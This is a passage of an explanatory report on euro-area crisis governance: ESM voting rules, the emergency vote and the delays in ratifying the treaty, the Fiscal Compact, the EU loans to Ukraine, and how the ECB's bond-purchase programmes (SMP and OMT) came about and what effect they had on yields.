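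Members vote in proportion to their capital, so a blocking minority needs more than 15%. The table uses the founding shares. Its last two columns cover the treaty's 80% majority for matters such as appointing the managing director and the 90% of capital needed for the treaty to take effect.

| Member | Share of capital | Could it block an emergency loan alone? | Could it block an 80% decision alone? | Could it delay the treaty's start alone? |
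|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | 20.4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | 17.9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spain | 11.9% | No | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | 5.7% | No | No | No |
| Finland | 1.8% | No | No | No |
| Slovakia | 0.8% | No | No | No |

Spain could block an emergency loan with the help of the Netherlands or Belgium. The Netherlands, Austria, Finland, Slovakia and Estonia together had 11.3% of the votes, so even if all five objected, they would need a larger ally to block a loan.

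Abstaining has a different effect in an emergency vote, because the threshold is a share of the votes cast. If abstentions do not count as votes, which is the usual reading, members with a combined share *n* can block a loan when:

*n* / (100 − *a*) > 15%

Here *a* is the combined share of the members that abstain. Spain's 11.9% is too small for a veto if every member votes. But if Germany abstains, even just to avoid taking sides, the remaining members hold 72.9% of the capital and Spain's share of the votes cast rises to 16.3%, which is enough for a veto.

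The emergency procedure covers only granting a loan, paying it out and telling the Commission to negotiate the conditions. Increasing the fund's capital still requires unanimity. The Slovak parliament's vote in October 2011, which did most to discredit the old rule, was about larger guarantees, so the emergency procedure would not have helped.

Finland objected to the procedure. Its parliament's constitutional committee was concerned that other countries could commit Finnish money against Finland's will. The final treaty partly addressed this concern. Whenever members approve a loan by emergency vote, the fund must move some of its reserves or paid-in capital into a separate buffer against losses on that loan. Losses would then fall first on money members had already paid, so an outvoted country would be less likely to face a sudden bill. The governors can release the buffer only by mutual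 agreement, so the outvoted country can veto its release.

Nobody had used the emergency procedure when Angel spoke to the ESM for its 2019 history, and it seems to have remained unused since. The ESM's *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026) contains the same rule. The fund's capital has grown only to about €715 billion as new members have joined, too little to have pushed Italy's share below 15%.

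An unused rule can still affect negotiations, because a small member gains less by refusing if it expects to lose the vote. Nobody has shown that this happened at the ESM. The Commission and the ECB would have good reason to hesitate to use the procedure, since a formal finding that the euro area was in danger could frighten investors further.

### Starting before everyone has ratified

The ESM treaty could take effect once states with 90% of the capital had ratified it, and the others could join later. In December 2011 the leaders brought the ESM's planned opening forward by a year, to July 2012. The opening then slipped by about three months, mainly because of a court case in Germany.

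Opponents challenged the ESM in three countries. In Estonia, the chancellor of justice, an official who checks whether laws are constitutional, objected to the emergency vote because it could commit the country's €1.3 billion share without its consent. The supreme court narrowly upheld the treaty in July 2012. In Ireland, a member of parliament, Thomas Pringle, argued that the ESM broke the no-bailout clause. The Irish supreme court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice but let the government ratify without waiting for the answer. In November 2012 the EU court held that the clause allows loans on strict conditions if the borrower remains responsible for its own debts, which settled the question that had worried Merkel in early 2010.

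The German case mattered most because the treaty could not take effect without Germany, which held 27% of the capital. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held a hearing on 10 July and ruled on 12 September. It allowed ratification on the condition that Germany first secured a guarantee, binding on the other members, that the treaty capped its payments at its €190 billion share of the capital.

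Germany completed its ratification on 27 September, and the treaty took effect that day. Estonia ratified it in early October, and the fund opened on 8 October 2012, almost 22 months after the leaders decided to create it. The 90% rule saved about a week by letting the treaty start without Estonia. It could not prevent the 11-week delay between the planned start date and Germany's ratification, because no workable threshold would have let the fund open without its largest contributor.

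### The British veto and the Fiscal Compact

At the December 2011 summit, the leaders also discussed stricter limits on government deficits. Merkel wanted to write them into the EU treaties, a change that required the consent of all 27 members. In return, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked for safeguards for Britain's financial industry. The others refused, and Cameron vetoed the treaty change.

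The other governments instead put the rules into a separate agreement, usually known as the Fiscal Compact. Its members promised to write a balanced-budget rule into national law, in most cases at constitutional level. In March 2012, 12 weeks after the veto, 25 of the 27 EU countries signed it, all except Britain and the Czech Republic.

The Fiscal Compact could take effect once 12 of the 17 euro countries had ratified it. This threshold counted countries rather than capital, so not even Germany could have stopped it alone. Each country was promising to limit its own deficit, which did not depend on contributions from the others. A rescue fund could not have used such a rule, because 12 small countries would not have had enough money.

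The ESM treaty also gave euro countries a reason to ratify the Fiscal Compact. From 1 March 2013, only countries that had ratified it could receive new ESM loans, so a government that might need a rescue could not safely stay out. This put no pressure on Britain, which did not use the euro and would never borrow from the ESM. But the other countries did not need Britain to take part, since the deficit limits were mainly for the euro countries.

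### The case for keeping the veto

German finance minister Schäuble told the ESM that he could not have supported the fund if Germany had lost its power to block decisions. Germany was providing 27% of the paid-in capital, and he had to answer for it to parliament, which had to answer to taxpayers.

Schäuble's argument is a good reason for a national veto, and it explains why Germany would not have joined without one, but it applies equally to Finland. Finland's share of the capital was €12.6 billion, or about €2,300 per inhabitant, almost the same as in Germany, and its finance minister also had to answer to a parliament. The 85% threshold gave Germany a veto but not Finland because the fund could survive without Finland's money. The argument therefore doesn't explain why Finland should have accepted the threshold.

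He also argued that consent helped make loans politically acceptable. Some of the smaller members had found it very hard to justify the Greek loans to their voters, and he thought a programme with every member's support at least met one important condition for being accepted. Unlike a government that voted for a loan, an outvoted one can blame its neighbours instead of defending the loan at home, and it may be slow to pay. The treaty's main penalty for a member that does not pay its share is the loss of its votes until it does, which would matter little to a country that the others were outvoting anyway.

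The Slovak case weakens this argument somewhat, because the need for unanimity in 2011 did not persuade SaS to accept the rescue fund.

### Italy and the revised ESM treaty

In 2021 the euro governments agreed that the ESM would also lend to the Single Resolution Fund, which pays for restructuring or closing failing banks, if that fund ran short in a banking crisis. The loans were supposed to be available from January 2022 and could have reached about €80 billion. This required changes to the existing treaty. The 90% rule does not apply to such changes, so every member has to ratify them.

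Italy is the only country that has not ratified the revised treaty. Bonini (2026), in *ESM*, reports that the dispute is over stricter terms for loans to governments. In May 2026, EU sources told Bonini that they had stopped pressing Italy because a general election was due in 2027. Bulgaria, which adopted the euro that January, had just ratified both the original treaty and the revised one. In November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mes* reported that there was still no sign of Italian ratification.

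Neither a 90% nor an 85% threshold would have solved this, because Italy's share is too large. The episode also illustrates the trap Scharpf described. The old treaty stays in force until Italy ratifies, and Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Eurogroup president, pointed out in June that it still lets the ESM do its main job. He called the delay a missed opportunity for Europe, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. No bond is about to mature, as Greece's was in May 2010, so neither Italy nor its partners lose much by waiting another month. That would change quickly in a banking crisis. In *Italy Should Ratify the ESM While it Still Can*, Buti and Vignali (2026) urge Italy to act while markets are calm.

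### Russian assets and loans to Ukraine

Since 2022, EU governments have used some of the same methods to support Ukraine against Russia's invasion. They froze the Russian central bank's assets in the EU that year, but they had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so one government's refusal could have released the money.

On 12 December 2025, the Council replaced this arrangement with a freeze based on Article 122, the clause behind the €60 billion fund of May 2010. The freeze relies on a different part of the clause, which allows measures suited to the economic situation and also needs only a qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) argues that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, and that both would damage the European economy.

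The freeze used to end unless all 27 governments renewed it, but under the new rule it continues until a qualified majority votes to end it, on a proposal from the Commission. Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money under the old rule by refusing to renew the freeze, but now they would have to win over most of the other members.

Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, has no doubt that dropping unanimity sped up the decision, but describes several drawbacks. The European Parliament has no vote on measures under Article 122, and governments have used the clause much more often in recent years. The Council adopted five such regulations between 2010 and 2022, and another six in 2022 and 2023. Countries outvoted this way may also retaliate by vetoing something else. Hungary's prime minister at the time, Viktor Orbán, called the freeze unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta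 reportedly asked for a written record that it should not set a precedent.

The legal basis is open to challenge too. The legal analysis *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy, where the treaties normally require unanimity, and that the Council exceeded its powers. The Council's economic argument has some basis, since the war has clearly cost EU countries a great deal. But if any foreign threat with economic effects is enough to invoke the clause, it could replace unanimity in much of foreign policy. So far it has not done so. In September 2026 Slovakia blocked a one-year extension of sanctions on Russian oligarchs (EUalive, *Slovakia blocks year-long extension of EU sanctions targeting Russian oligarchs*, 2026).

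#### Lending as a group of 24

The governments willing to lend to Ukraine left the others out of the loan. On 18 December 2025 the EU's leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion through enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets some member states use the EU's institutions for a project the rest do not join. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia would have no financial obligations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

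This did not remove their vetoes completely. The EU would borrow the money using its budget as the guarantee. That required a change to its long-term budget, which needs the consent of all 27 member states. In February 2026 the Council approved two of the three necessary laws, but Hungary blocked the third, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan* (2026).

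Hungary was delaying a loan that would cost it nothing. Hungary and Slovakia were in a dispute with Ukraine over Russian oil, which had stopped reaching them in January after a pipeline was damaged. Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reports that the EU approved the loan on 23 April, after the oil had begun to flow again. That was 126 days after the leaders' agreement. When Slovakia left the Greek loans in 2010, the other lenders could go ahead without it. The 24 willing states could not do the same in 2026 because they were relying on a guarantee that belonged to all 27.

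The same problem returned within months, when the Commission proposed in November 2026 to lend Ukraine another €45 billion. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said after a summit on 26 and 27 November that 24 governments had supported the loan. That was enough for the loan, but its guarantee again needed all 27 (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*).

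This time the largest contributor also objected to letting others stay out. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, refused to approve the EU's next seven-year budget unless every member helped to pay for Ukraine. Robert Fico, who is again Slovakia's prime minister, called this blackmail. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, complained that his country would lose €3.2 billion under the new budget and wanted the money back before approving another loan. Hungary's new government is friendlier to Ukraine than Orbán's was, but said it could not afford to contribute.

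Leaving out a holdout adds little to what the other members must pay when it happens once and the holdout is small. Slovakia's departure in 2010 removed about 1% of the money. If members learn that they can refuse to contribute, more may do so, and the rest will have to cover a larger share. EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan* (2026) reported before the summit that Bulgaria also planned to stay out. Merz was trying to prevent this by tying the loan to the budget, but the budget also needs unanimity, so each side could block something the other wanted. The summit ended after 14 hours without agreement on either, and Costa postponed the loan until the leaders' next meeting in mid-December.

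## How was the European Central Bank able to act in 2012?

The ECB could buy government bonds in the market without a unanimous vote or any parliament's approval. By the summer of 2012 it had been buying them on and off for two years without ending the panic. In September it offered to buy them without a preset limit, although the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, voted against the plan.

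### Limited purchases, 2010–2011

On 10 May 2010, hours after finance ministers had agreed on the €500 billion package, the ECB (2010) announced the Securities Markets Programme (SMP), under which it would buy government and private bonds in markets that had stopped working properly. The official purpose was to repair the transmission of monetary policy, the process by which the ECB's interest rate affects what households and firms pay to borrow. When investors sell off Spanish government bonds, Spanish banks also find it harder to borrow and charge their customers more, so a cut in the ECB's rate may do little for a firm in Madrid. On this reasoning, the bond purchases were monetary policy, not aid to a government.

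The ECB also promised to sterilise the purchases. It would create new euros to pay for the bonds, then absorb the same amount from the banking system so that the total would not grow. The announcement included no amount or conditions, although the Governing Council "took note" of governments' promises to meet their budget targets.

Axel Weber, the Bundesbank's president, attacked the purchases as printing money for spendthrift states and resigned in February 2011. He had been the favourite to succeed Trichet at the ECB, but the job went to Mario Draghi, governor of the Bank of Italy. Merkel's economic adviser, Jens Weidmann, took over the Bundesbank.

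In early August 2011 the panic reached Italy and Spain. After an emergency teleconference on 7 August, the ECB (2011) said it would "actively implement" the SMP. The Irish Times' *ECB ready to start buying Italian and Spanish bonds* explained that this meant buying the two countries' debt. Leaders had agreed on 21 July to let the EFSF buy bonds in the market, but the last parliament did not ratify the change until 13 October, so the ECB was standing in for a rescue fund that could not yet buy them.

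The ECB had little control over what governments did in return for its help. According to Bloomberg Markets' *3 words and 3 trillion*, Trichet and Draghi had signed a letter demanding far-reaching reforms in Italy in exchange for support. Days after the ECB started buying Italian bonds, the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, dropped some of the promised reforms, according to Reuters' *Inside Mario Draghi's euro rescue plan* (2012). The ECB could stop its purchases in response, but that would drive Italian yields back up and reduce the value of the bonds it had just bought.

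ECB officials repeatedly said that the purchases would end. Yves Mersch, the governor of Luxembourg's central bank, told MNI (2011), a financial news agency, that they were "limited in scope and time" and a bridge until governments acted. He compared the EFSF to a fire brigade that had a hose but no water. At a press conference on 8 December, Draghi likewise called the SMP "neither eternal nor infinite" (Draghi and Constâncio, 2011, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*).

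The ECB meant these assurances for critics who feared that it was financing governments, but investors also learned from them that it would stop buying. Suppose investors hold €1,000 billion of a country's bonds and expect the central bank to stop after buying €200 billion. Anyone who thinks the price will fall when it stops has a reason to sell now. The purchases help the first sellers without persuading other investors to keep their bonds. If investors expect the central bank to buy with no limit on amount or time, they have no need to rush to sell.

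The purchases were also small relative to the markets they were supposed to calm. The ECB's *Details on securities holdings acquired under the Securities Markets Programme* shows that it held bonds with a face value of €218 billion at the end of 2012, including €102.8 billion from Italy and €44.3 billion from Spain, about 5% of each country's public debt. The ECB had bought somewhat more, but some bonds had already matured. Private investors also feared that the ECB would insist on being repaid before them. If it did, each purchase would increase the remaining private bondholders' losses in a default, just as the official rescue loans did.

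### Three-year loans to banks

In December 2011 the ECB tried to help by offering banks three-year loans for as much as they wanted to borrow against acceptable collateral. The need was urgent because about €230 billion of bank bonds would mature in the first three months of 2012. According to Central Banking's *European Central Bank lends $712 billion to banks*, 523 banks borrowed €489 billion in December and 800 banks borrowed €529.5 billion in February. Draghi put the net increase in ECB lending at about half a trillion euros, because banks used part of the money to replace earlier ECB loans.

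The loans could help governments indirectly. A bank that borrowed €100 million from the ECB at 1% and bought Spanish bonds yielding 5% would earn €4 million a year if Spain kept paying. But it would also own more Spanish debt, so it would lose more if bond prices fell. After the first round, Euromoney's *ECB* judged that the loans had made it easier for banks to fund themselves but had not relieved the pressure on governments.

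### Italy and Spain hold up a summit

When EU leaders met in Brussels on 28 June 2012, Spain's ten-year bond yield was 6.9%. Spain had just asked for help with its banks, and Italy had too much debt for the existing rescue funds to cover.

The leaders were due to approve a €120 billion growth package, including infrastructure investment and more capital for the EU's development lender. *Battle over Spain, Italy rescue erupts at EU summit* (Baker and Toyer) cites officials who said that the Italian and Spanish prime ministers, Mario Monti and Mariano Rajoy, refused to approve it until Germany approved quick action to reduce their countries' borrowing costs. Since the European Council works by consensus, two leaders could hold up a decision for all 27.

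Creditor states had used their vetoes over loans to set the terms, and two countries in trouble were now using the same tactic on the growth package. They probably had little to lose by making the threat. They stood to benefit from the package too, but its investment projects would take years to pay off, while Spain had to sell bonds immediately at yields of nearly 7%.

After more than 13 hours of talks, the euro area leaders made several promises, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012):

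- The ESM could put capital directly into troubled banks once the euro area had a common bank supervisor involving the ECB. Spain would then not have to borrow the money itself and add it to its public debt.
- The rescue funds could be used "in a flexible and efficient manner" to calm markets for countries that kept to their existing budget and reform commitments.
- The rescue loans for Spain's banks would not rank ahead of private creditors.

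Observers cited in DW's *EU growth deal agreed* (2012) said Merkel appeared to have dropped her demand that bank rescue money always go through governments. In return, Germany got common bank supervision first.

Little of this could help soon. The statement said only that the ESM "could, following a regular decision, have the possibility" of supporting banks directly. In July the Eurogroup postponed even the technical talks on direct support until September. The ESM itself was on hold pending a ruling by the German constitutional court. On the morning of 26 July, the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds reached a record 7.6%.

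### The London speech

Later that morning, Draghi told an investment conference in London that the ECB, within its mandate, was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". He added, "And believe me, it will be enough." Spain's yield fell to 7% the same day, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012).

The speech contained a legal argument for buying bonds, but no plan to do so. Draghi (2012), in *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*, attributed part of the extra yield that investors demanded from some governments to the risk of default, and part to the fear that their countries would leave the euro and repay in a weaker currency. He argued that the ECB could act against premiums that did not come from the borrower's own weakness, and against premiums large enough to disrupt monetary policy.

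Suppose Spain pays 7% to borrow and Germany pays 1.5%. The risk of default might account for 3.5 points of the difference, and the risk that Spain leaves the euro for the other two. The ECB would have a strong case for trying to remove those two points. But nobody can observe this split directly. When a reporter asked Draghi a week later how much of the spreads came from fear of a break-up, he gave no figure and pointed instead to signs that the currency area was fragmenting, such as a fall in the cross-border share of money market lending from 60% to 40% in about a year. The argument therefore left a lot to the Governing Council's judgement.

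It is unclear how much Draghi's colleagues knew in advance. Reuters reported that neither they nor his aides had expected such a sweeping promise. Draghi maintained that every word of the speech had come up at earlier Governing Council meetings. Secret papers on new ways to buy bonds had been circulating inside the ECB since June. In early July the Dutch central bank governor, Klaas Knot, asked Draghi whether he had something in mind, and Draghi replied, "Nothing concrete yet. But it needs to be big." Both accounts could be true, because colleagues could have discussed the options without agreeing to a public promise. *After a Tumultuous Stint, Mario Draghi Is Leaving the ECB* (Smith, 2019) reports that Draghi had not sought their approval for the wording.

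By speaking before the Governing Council had agreed, Draghi changed what would happen if it failed to agree. On 25 July, failure to agree would have left policy unchanged. A day later, it would have meant abandoning a promise that investors had already acted on, and yields would probably have jumped. Opponents could still vote no, but rejecting the idea had become much more dangerous.

### Six weeks of persuasion

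Draghi phoned Weidmann soon after the speech and got a lukewarm response. Jörg Asmussen, an ECB Executive Board member who had stalled for time as Germany's deputy finance minister in May 2010, alerted Merkel. Another board member, Benoît Cœuré, informed the French government. The next day Merkel and the new French president, François Hollande, said in a joint statement that they were "determined to do everything to protect" the euro area.

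Over coffee on 30 July, Weidmann told Draghi that he would oppose any return to bond purchases. On 1 August Draghi and Cœuré presented an outline to the national governors over dinner. According to Reuters, Knot and the Finnish governor, Erkki Liikanen, had reservations, but only Weidmann was completely opposed.

The Governing Council met the next day and unanimously endorsed the pledge to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro as a stable currency, according to the 2 August *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012). All but one member also backed guidance under which the ECB "may undertake" bond purchases large enough to reach their objective. Draghi insisted that this was guidance for the ECB's expert committees and not yet a decision, and that the votes would be counted when the details were ready.

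The council had 23 seats, but Reuters' account implies that one was vacant that summer, leaving five Executive Board members and 17 national governors. If so, 21 of the 22 members supported the guidance.

Weidmann had asked Draghi to tell reporters that support was not unanimous. Draghi did so, but also named Weidmann, which broke with the ECB's usual practice and angered several of his colleagues. Investors were disappointed by the lack of detail.

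The argument then became public. In an interview with *Der Spiegel*, Weidmann compared the plan to an addictive drug, and a leading politician from Merkel's Bavarian sister party called Draghi a forger. The newspaper *Bild* reported that Weidmann had considered resigning, which sources at the Bundesbank denied. Asmussen, worried about Weidmann's isolation, pressed for tough conditions and a role for the IMF. About half a dozen members of the Governing Council sympathised with Weidmann and feared that governments would abandon reforms once the ECB was buying their bonds, as Berlusconi had done.

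Draghi worked out the final terms of Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) over the first weekend of September. The Governing Council approved OMT on 6 September, with one vote against. Draghi did not name the dissenter this time, telling reporters, "It is up to you to guess" (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*).

The decision came 42 days after the speech, half the time the 17 euro countries had needed to ratify the EFSF enlargement. This comparison slightly overstates the ECB's speed, because the ECB had announced the terms but still had to write the legal act, and no country had asked for help. But yields had started to fall on the day of the speech, before the Governing Council had voted on anything.

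### What the ECB offered

The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) sets out the terms. The table compares them with the SMP, which ended the same day.

| | SMP, 2010–2012 | OMT, from September 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for purchases | No formal rescue programme | An EFSF or ESM programme with strict conditions |
| Amount | Limited, according to ECB officials | No limit set in advance |
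| Bonds | An average of 4.3 years left to run at the end of 2012 | Mainly bonds with one to three years left |
| Ranking in a default | No promise of equal treatment | Equal with private creditors |
| Effect on the money supply | Sterilised | Sterilised |
| Breakdown by country | Only after the programme ended | Monthly |

As before, the ECB would buy only on the secondary market. A ten-year bond with two years left would qualify. Draghi said the ECB chose short maturities partly because buying them was closer to ordinary monetary policy. The choice also gave governments a reason to sell more short-term debt, which they would have to refinance more often. Draghi acknowledged this risk and promised to watch for it.

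Equal ranking, which lawyers call *pari passu*, dealt with the fear that ECB purchases would push private investors to the back of the queue.

Draghi justified the lack of a limit on purchases with the same reasoning as De Grauwe. He told reporters that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium", in which investors' fears fed on themselves. He said a central bank could break this cycle, but bad policies had helped to put these countries in it. The plan therefore needed "two legs": ECB purchases and reforms by governments. He thought earlier purchases had failed because they were not accompanied by reforms.

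The condition weakened the promise to buy bonds, however. The ECB said it would stop buying if a government broke the terms of its programme, so investors could not count on it in every case. If Spain had missed its targets during a panic, the ECB would have had to either abandon its condition or stop buying the bonds it had promised to support. It kept full discretion over when to start, continue or stop buying, so nobody could know in advance which it would choose.

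### Why the ECB could decide

Weidmann could not stop the plan because he had only one of 22 votes. Even with the half-dozen members who sympathised with him, he would have been well short of a majority. Under unanimity he could have blocked OMT alone. He could also have blocked it under a rule like the ESM's emergency vote, with the national central banks' votes weighted by capital and an 85% majority required, because Germany's share was about 27%. With a veto, he might have bargained for stricter terms instead of refusing everything, but his position at the August dinner does not suggest much room for compromise.

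The voting rule does less to explain why the other members supported OMT. Finland had threatened to withhold its consent to rescues unless it got collateral, and the Dutch government was also a reluctant lender. Yet the two countries' central bank governors, Liikanen and Knot, ended up supporting OMT. They were independent and did not have to win over a parliament or a coalition partner first. Replacing unanimity with majority voting among finance ministers would not have had the same effect, because the ministers would still have had to defend their votes at home.

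Draghi could legally have passed the plan with a bare majority, but he spent weeks trying to win over almost everyone. If Weidmann had resigned, as Weber had, the backlash in Germany might have ruined the plan. Members who could not block it therefore still influenced its terms. Reuters attributes the strict conditions attached to OMT to Weidmann's resistance and to manoeuvring by his sympathisers.

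The ECB could also create the euros it needed, while the EFSF had to borrow against guarantees that parliaments had approved. Taxpayers still faced some risk from the purchases because, as Draghi confirmed, the national central banks would share the risk according to their shares in the ECB's capital. If the ECB had bought €100 billion of bonds and lost 30% of the money, Germany's share of the loss would have been about €8 billion. The loss would probably have reached the German government as smaller profits from the Bundesbank over many years, and the Bundestag would not have voted on the purchases.

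The ECB acted under a mandate that predated the crisis and did not need a treaty change. Article 18 of its statute allowed purchases in the market, and Draghi cited the article on 6 September when a reporter asked about the ban on financing governments. It was disputed whether the article covered purchases on this scale and for this purpose, and the courts later had to settle the question.

#### Support from Berlin

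Merkel could not order the ECB to act or forbid it from acting, but her opposition could have made the pledge much less convincing. Investors would have wondered whether Germany would approve the rescue programme that OMT required, or whether it might eventually leave the currency union.

Merkel stayed mostly quiet in public after her July statement with Hollande. In mid-August, on a trip to Canada, she called Draghi's policy "completely in line" with that of Europe's leaders. According to Reuters' sources, she also complained to aides that Germans were attacking Draghi unfairly because he was Italian. She was preparing for an election in 2013 and did not want the euro to break up before it. The ECB could calm the markets without her having to ask the Bundestag for more money.

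The position of Schäuble, her finance minister, is less clear. Bloomberg Markets says he and Draghi often argued in private over the years, and counts him among the critics whom Draghi sent allies to win over. In Reuters' account of that summer, however, the German attacks on the plan came from the Bundesbank, the Bavarian conservatives and the press. If Schäuble supported the plan, he seems to have done so mainly by letting it go ahead.

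### Did the ECB get round the unanimity rule?

Only partly. The Governing Council could announce OMT by majority vote, but it could not use it for Spain without the euro governments. Under the ECB's terms, the process would have had several stages:

1. Spain applies to the EFSF or ESM, either for a full rescue or for a precautionary credit line, which is meant for countries that can still borrow in the market.
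2. Officials negotiate budget and reform conditions with Spain, with help from the IMF if it agrees to take part.
3. The other euro governments approve the programme, normally by mutual agreement, and some of them have to consult their parliaments.
4. The Governing Council decides by majority whether monetary policy justifies buying Spanish bonds, and how many.
5. The ECB keeps buying until it has achieved its aim, or stops if Spain breaks the conditions.

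Draghi described an approved programme as necessary but not sufficient for ECB purchases. Governments could therefore stop the purchases by refusing a programme, but could not force the ECB to buy. When asked in August whether Monti had to request a programme and accept its conditions before the rescue funds or the ECB could reduce Italy's borrowing costs, Draghi replied that this was "exactly the right way to read it".

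This gave the governments more control than they had over the SMP. In 2010 and 2011 the ECB had bought bonds without waiting for them to approve a programme for each country. In 2012 the ECB, which could decide by majority, chose to make its purchases depend on a body that normally decided unanimously. Draghi considered this condition the most important difference between the two programmes, because the reforms would have the backing of the borrower's own government and of "the other governments that have to vote in favour". Under this condition, ministers who could withhold a loan judged a country's budget, instead of unelected central bankers.

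Under this condition, Finland or Germany could still have vetoed a programme for Spain, which was the problem the ECB was trying to solve, but a refusal would have harmed them far more than before. If Spain had applied for a €50 billion credit line in 2011, a lender who refused would have denied it €50 billion. After September 2012, the same refusal would also have denied Spain ECB purchases with no preset limit, during a panic that could spread to Italy. A government that wanted the euro to survive would have found it hard to justify. The creditors could also get the larger benefit while risking less of their own money, because the rescue fund could provide a small loan while the ECB did most of the buying.

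No country applied for OMT, so this reasoning was never tested. The governments kept their veto over its use, and investors calmed down without any government having to decide whether to exercise it.

### Did the governments make the pledge possible?

Several accounts give much of the credit to the June summit. Herman Van Rompuy, who chaired the European Council, recalled that Draghi came into his office on the morning of 29 June looking relieved and called the agreement on banking supervision "the game-changer we need". Van Rompuy later argued that the ECB could approve OMT only because the leaders had made that political decision first. Officials who spoke to reporters in September 2012 also traced the plan to the summit, according to Bloomberg's *Playing out, ECB's anti-crisis diplomacy*. According to Bruegel's *Euro crisis turning point*, OMT would probably not have been possible without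 the summit. Véron (2015) goes further in *Europe's radical banking union* and calls the decision to start a banking union the decisive factor.

A plausible reason for the connection is that a central bank that buys a country's bonds to keep it in the euro risks large losses if governments then let the currency union fall apart. By agreeing to share control over their banks, the leaders gave the ECB some evidence that they would hold the union together. In his London speech, Draghi called the summit "a real success" just before making the pledge.

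But Van Rompuy had an interest in crediting a summit he had chaired, and the ECB had an interest in presenting its decision as independent. Bloomberg Markets describes Draghi as unimpressed by the agreement, which it calls little more than "a plan to come up with a plan". When a reporter asked on 2 August what had changed since the previous month, Draghi cited a worsening crisis, particularly a sudden rise in short-term yields in several countries, and did not mention the summit.

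The pledge also relied on earlier agreements in a more concrete way, because the OMT terms required a programme from the EFSF or ESM. The ECB could not have offered OMT in this form without the funds that governments had spent two years building. Banking union was not a condition for OMT, and the common supervisor did not exist yet. The evidence that banking union was decisive is mostly recollections and the order of events.

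The order does fit a longer pattern of the ECB acting soon after governments. It started buying government bonds under the Securities Markets Programme (SMP) on the morning after governments agreed on the first rescue fund. It extended the purchases to Italy and Spain 17 days after the July 2011 summit, and Draghi made his pledge 27 days after the June 2012 summit. The ECB may have been waiting each time for governments to act first. Or the same panic may have pushed both to act, and the ECB may have needed less time to prepare its response once leaders had finished theirs.

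Draghi's behaviour in late 2011 suggests that some of the ECB's delay was deliberate. On 1 December he told the European Parliament that a "fiscal compact" between governments had to come first and that other elements might follow. A week later he denied that his remarks signalled larger bond purchases. After leaders agreed on the compact, he suspended purchases because he wanted governments to do more, according to Bloomberg Markets. Trichet had warned him that governments did not always keep their promises. If the ECB was waiting for governments to commit themselves, their slow, unanimous bargaining also held it back, even though it was the one institution that did not need unanimity to act.

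## Did the pledge end the crisis, and what did it cost?

Draghi's pledge ended the panic in the bond markets without the ECB buying any bonds under OMT, but the slump continued in the countries that had been in trouble. Scharpf pointed out in *No Exit from the Euro-Rescuing Trap?* (March 2014) that public debts were generally higher than at the start of the crisis and that youth unemployment had passed 55% in some of the borrowing countries.

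### What the announcements did to yields

*ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2017) compares yields at the end of the day before each ECB announcement with yields at the end of the day after. It uses two dates for the SMP, in May 2010 and August 2011, and three in 2012 for OMT: Draghi's speech, the August press conference and the September launch.

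Two-year yields fell in response to both the SMP and OMT, by around 200 basis points in Italy and Spain, around 500 in Portugal and Ireland, and more than 1,000 in Greece. The ECB's three-year loans to banks had a much smaller effect, and the largest fall was about 50 basis points, in Spain. According to a review of the research in *Dispelling the Shadow of Fiscal Dominance?* (Havlik, Heinemann and colleagues, 2021), Altavilla and colleagues also found that yields fell by about 200 basis points in Italy and Spain after the OMT announcements, and found no effect in Germany or France.

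Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried to work out why yields fell. Besides the risks of default and a euro exit, the extra yield on a Spanish bond can reflect a shortage of buyers, which they call market segmentation. If Spanish banks run short of money to buy bonds and foreign funds stay away, the price can fall below what most investors think the bonds are worth.

To isolate the risk of default, they looked at bonds that the same governments had issued in dollars under foreign law. A government that leaves the euro can convert its domestic debts into the new currency by law, but it cannot convert these bonds, so their extra yield should reflect only the risk of default.

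They estimated the risk of a euro exit using one large, fairly safe company in each country, because a new currency would also change the value of companies' domestic debts. In Italy, they compared the yield on a euro bond from the energy company ENI with the price of insurance against an ENI default. This insurance did not cover a change of currency, so a gap between the two should show how much investors feared one. The insurance in Spain and Portugal did cover it, so they compared the insurance with each company's foreign-currency bonds. They attributed the rest of each government's extra yield to segmentation.

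Suppose a government's euro bonds yield 6 percentage points more than a safe investment, and its dollar bonds yield 3 points more because of default risk. The company's securities suggest that another 0.8 points of the euro bonds' extra yield come from fear of a euro exit, which leaves 2.2 points for segmentation. After an announcement, the extra yield on the euro bonds falls to 4 points, with 2.2 from default risk, 0.5 from exit risk and 1.3 from segmentation. Default risk therefore accounts for 0.8 points (40%) of the 2-point fall, exit risk for 0.3 (15%) and segmentation for 0.9 (45%). The actual estimates for Spain were close to this.

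| Country | Default risk | Fear of a euro exit | Market segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Spain | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Portugal | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Average | 37% | 13% | 50% |

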